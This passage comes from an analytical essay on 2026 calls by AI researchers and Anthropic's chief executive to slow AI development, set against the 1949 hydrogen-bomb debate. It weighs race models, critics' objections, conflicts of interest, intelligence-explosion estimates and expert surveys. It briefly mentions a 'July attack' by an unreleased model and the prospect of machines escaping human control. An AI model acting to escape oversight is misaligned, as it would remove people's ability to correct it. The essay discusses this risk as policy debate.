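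Trump's remark about winning is a strategic claim, and the same article describes a way to examine it. Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigned for a pause in 2023, modelled a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how sure the players are that there is a prize. The larger the winner's advantage, the fewer situations in which an agreement is rational for both. A president who says the winner takes everything therefore makes a deal harder to reach, whether or not he is right. The article places Amodei's plan in the part of the model where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. In that case it would help to persuade the laggard that a catastrophe would be severe, but Amodei gave three paragraphs to restricting China's chips and one sentence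 to sharing incident data with Beijing.

China's response was no more encouraging. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which treated the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The 1949 majority's hope that restraint would set an example was its weakest strategic judgment. Amodei relies less on setting an example because he wants to keep the export controls, but his third step still needs a willing partner.

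Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down. Senior members of his staff seem to disagree, since Zhao and Dawn Song, a Meta vice-president who also co-wrote the September paper, both signed the July letter. The signatories argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. Zuckerberg's doubt would be more convincing if companies regularly let rivals get ahead for the sake of safety. Anthropic says it has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, so a company can delay briefly, but that is much less than the extra year or two Amodei wanted.

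Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but he took no part in their paper. He thinks that large language models, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the explosion may be far off, and slowing down now would sacrifice some progress for little gain. One reply is that an explosion requires only a machine that is good at AI research, not one that matches people at everything. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, where code either runs or fails and experiments give quick results. The July attack didn't require human-level intelligence either.

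Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that large language models are too unreliable to amount to general intelligence. Yet in 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Someone who doubts forecasts of an intelligence explosion can still want slower development, because unreliable systems in wide use can also do harm.

Another technical objection is that a slowdown would be hard to police. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 nuclear treaty banned only the tests that other countries could detect from a distance. Nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement that way, because a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Fermi and Rabi handled this problem better in 1949 because their pledge covered a weapon that needed a detectable test. Embedded evaluators would help inside the United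 States, but not in China unless China let them in.

Other critics complained that the researchers had said too little. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of human extinction from AI for many years. He went through the July letter clause by clause and accused it of understating the danger. He said experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or more than 90, and that if engineers gave such estimates for a bridge collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. His range leaves out experts like LeCun, and closing a bridge doesn't give a rival an advantage, as slowing AI development could. Still, his complaint shows a drawback of consensus statements. Mowshowitz thought the wording was ambiguous on purpose, so that people with different fears could sign it. A reader therefore can't tell whether a given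 signatory is worried about more hacking or about the end of humanity. Fermi, Rabi and the majority recorded that kind of difference in their separate annexes.

After Amodei's second essay, Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and said that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to impose one (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Elected politicians hold positions on both sides of Amodei's, so he can hardly have closed off the public's choices.

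### Who gains from a slowdown?

Dave Karpf, a scholar who has long criticised technology executives, accepts that Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that the plan is still a series of proposals that benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Before Anthropic went public in November, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that large companies can bear the cost of heavy regulation and new ones can't. The economist George Stigler argued half a century ago that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them, which is one answer to Trump's question about why executives would ask for it.

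A financial interest affects how much weight to give a claim that nobody else can check, though it doesn't make the claim false. Support for an industry-wide limit is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company in the lead keeps its lead if everyone slows down together. Delays that rivals don't share are better evidence. Besides the six weeks, Anthropic reported that it had moved more than 100 people from improving its models to safety and security, and that it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to research the next. These steps put it at some disadvantage, but they are small compared with the danger that Amodei describes, which leaves him open to the obvious objection that someone who believes in that danger should do more.

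Karpf's most practical criticism concerns the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors matter because the government behind them can impose heavy fines, and that underpaid evaluators with desks at Anthropic would end up applying for jobs there. The American Conservative adds that METR, the non-profit evaluator Amodei named, received part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic has since hired another evaluator, Accenture, for a reported billion dollars over five years, and a contract that large makes Accenture look less independent too.

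Amodei's second essay answers some of this criticism. The legislation he proposes would let government agencies or authorised outsiders block a model they judged too dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz also quotes him as saying that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits, a position that a company wanting only a cartel would not take.

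Several of the September paper's 22 authors have less to gain. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, Bengio runs a non-profit, and Andrew Barto is at a university. But at least five, Pachocki, Clark, Korinek, Song and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, have posts at companies that develop AI. Even with independent authors, the paper relies on company data. One of its main pieces of evidence is a rise in the share of Anthropic's research done by its AI with only high-level supervision, from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic measured this itself, partly by using its own models as judges. Outsiders could not have collected that figure, so they need insiders to provide it and somebody to audit those insiders.

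Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Zuckerberg competes with Anthropic, and LeCun founded a company to develop an alternative to the systems he criticises. If having an interest disqualified people from speaking, few who know how the systems work could speak.

### How far can we trust the forecasts?

The most striking figure in the September paper is that AI could one day make a year's progress in about five weeks. It depends on how much progress a given amount of research buys, which economists of innovation express as a number, r. Roughly, r is how many times software doubles in effectiveness each time the total research done so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means a larger research workforce. If we write S for the effectiveness of the software and E for the total research effort so far, the simplest model has two parts:

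- S = E^r, because research improves the software.
- E grows at a rate proportional to S, because the software does the research.

In this model each doubling of S takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | Progress slows down |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | Progress stays steady |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | Progress speeds up |
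| 1.9 | 0.72 | Progress speeds up fast |

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the history of three areas of AI research to estimate r, a measure of returns to research, at between about 1.2 and 1.9, according to 董's Chinese summary, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. From these estimates, the authors calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year's progress would take about five weeks. In the simple model, software has to improve about a million times over to reach that speed if r is 1.2, but only about 130 times over if r is 1.9. The authors also assume that returns to research stay roughly as high as they have been. That may fail if AI researchers need more chips for their experiments, because better software does not by itself make more chips. The paper allows for an explosion, a one-off speedup by some multiple,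 or gains that quickly fizzle out. Its 22 authors wrote that "preliminary" evidence suggests an explosion is possible, which is about as much as the numbers support.

Surveys can show whether other researchers share their worry. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned people who had published at six leading AI venues, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 15 per cent of those invited answered, which came to 2,778 people. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent at 5 per cent. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, they split:

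| Preferred pace | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower or somewhat slower | 35% |
| The current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster or much faster | 38% |

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers as a body did not favour slower development, so people who call for it cannot use the survey to claim that they speak for the profession. The survey predates the agents that alarmed Amodei, and opinion may well have changed since. The 85 per cent who did not respond may also think differently.

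The same survey gives reasons to distrust its forecasts. The median forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Other respondents, asked about every occupation instead, gave 2116, though machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The median estimate of the chance of extinction rose to 10 per cent when the question specified losing control of AI as the cause, although that is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. A figure of 5 or 10 per cent quoted as the experts' view therefore partly reflects how the question was worded.

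Researchers have been more willing to act on their own responsibilities. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 524 who responded (17 per cent of those contacted), 59 per cent agreed that institutions in their field should review research for possible harm before publishing it, and 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have higher priority. Most respondents therefore thought that considering consequences was part of their job, but that is different from agreeing that they should tell governments how fast AI development should go.

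*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with only 25 researchers at leading companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about how soon it would come and what governments should do, and the academics were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than the company researchers. Company researchers may be less sceptical because they see unreleased systems, or because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to join AI companies. The interviews can't separate these two explanations.

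Forecasting results give the worried researchers some support. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists competed with superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. The AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at about 0.4 per cent. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the specialists expected it in 2030, but AI reached that standard in July 2025. On four short-term questions about AI that have since been resolved, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the specialists 24.6 per cent. The institute found that the median expert on its newer panel also appears to underestimate progress.

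People who say that AI is moving faster than most forecasters expect have been right so far, and specialists have been more accurate than generalists. This is some evidence for Amodei's first claim but little for the others. The institute found that accuracy about the near term was not associated with either high or low estimates of extinction risk, so someone who correctly forecasts the result of a mathematics contest may still be wrong about whether machines will escape control.

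Individual records point in the other direction. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. He was partly right about the technology, since software became good at reading many kinds of scan. But he was wrong about the job, which was outside his field, and hospitals still need radiologists ten years later. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. By Anthropic's own count, AI wrote just over 80 per cent of the company's code in May 2026, fourteen months later, and few places were more likely to reach that level. He was too early, but closer than most people would have guessed. If his forecast of six to twelve months for the botnet is off by a similar factor, governments have longer to prepare than he thinks, but would still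 be wise to start.

### How 2026 differs from 1949

In 1949 secrecy gave the advisers one of their best justifications for raising a moral question, since few others could. Today newspapers, churches, unions and members of Congress can all argue about AI, so researchers have less need to raise the ethical questions. The worry that a small circle of experts will persuade an official in private has also mostly gone. Karpf could read Amodei's essay and publish a reply five days later, whereas the advisers and their critics often could not read each other's arguments. On balance publicity strengthens the case for speaking out, because mistakes made in public do less harm. But some of the most important facts are still private. The July attack came from an unreleased model, and only a company knows how much of its research it has automated. On those facts the old justification holds, because outsiders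 can only guess if insiders keep quiet.

Financial interests weaken the signatories' testimony. Fermi and Rabi stood to gain nothing if the country renounced the Super. Many of the 2026 signatories own shares in companies whose value depends on what governments decide, and they continue to build the systems they warn about. Lawfare, discussing an earlier essay by Amodei, had already recommended some scepticism because of his financial stake, while still advising policymakers to consider his views. That seems right. Conflicts of interest are a reason to demand the data and have someone else check it, but they don't take away anyone's right to speak. Barring people with a stake from speaking would silence most of those who could report a danger.

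AI researchers who call for slower development while still building AI avoid one accusation that critics of the hydrogen bomb faced. Gray and Morgan could accuse Oppenheimer of lacking enthusiasm, but nobody can say that Anthropic's staff have held back American AI. Continuing to build also makes these researchers less convincing. People notice when someone's conduct matches the warning, as when Bethe, who thought the hydrogen bomb would ruin the world, at first stayed out of the project.

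The eight advisers at the October meeting all opposed an all-out effort, but Teller, Lawrence and Alvarez disagreed. A president who heard only from the eight might have thought that physicists were united. That mistake would be hard to make about AI, since LeCun is publicly less worried than Hinton, and Soares more so. This disagreement weakens any claim that governments should defer to the experts, since they would first have to choose which ones. It strengthens the case for letting researchers speak, because a listener who hears them contradict each other is less likely to mistake a moral or strategic opinion for a scientific finding. It also obliges researchers to say where they disagree, which the carefully ambiguous July letter did not do.

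The committee of 1949 was answering questions from an agency that served one president, who would make the decision. In 2026 the researchers were addressing Washington, Beijing, their competitors and the public, mostly without being asked. They had a stronger right to speak because they owed no official a purely technical report, but their advice is less useful because no one is obliged to answer it and each audience can easily leave the matter to another. Trump could refuse to slow AI down and still back part of the plan. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the leading companies, advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

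Because AI companies control the technology, they could also set the pace of development without any official, which the advisers of 1949 could not do. Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed the July letter while noting that a coordinated slowdown raised antitrust problems, and Amodei's second step would need the government's help for the same reason. Antitrust law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, but here it also helps prevent a few executives from privately deciding a public question, how fast AI may advance. Such an agreement would break even the weak version of the rule, that experts should not decide. By asking for legislation instead, the executives leave the decision to Congress, which can refuse.
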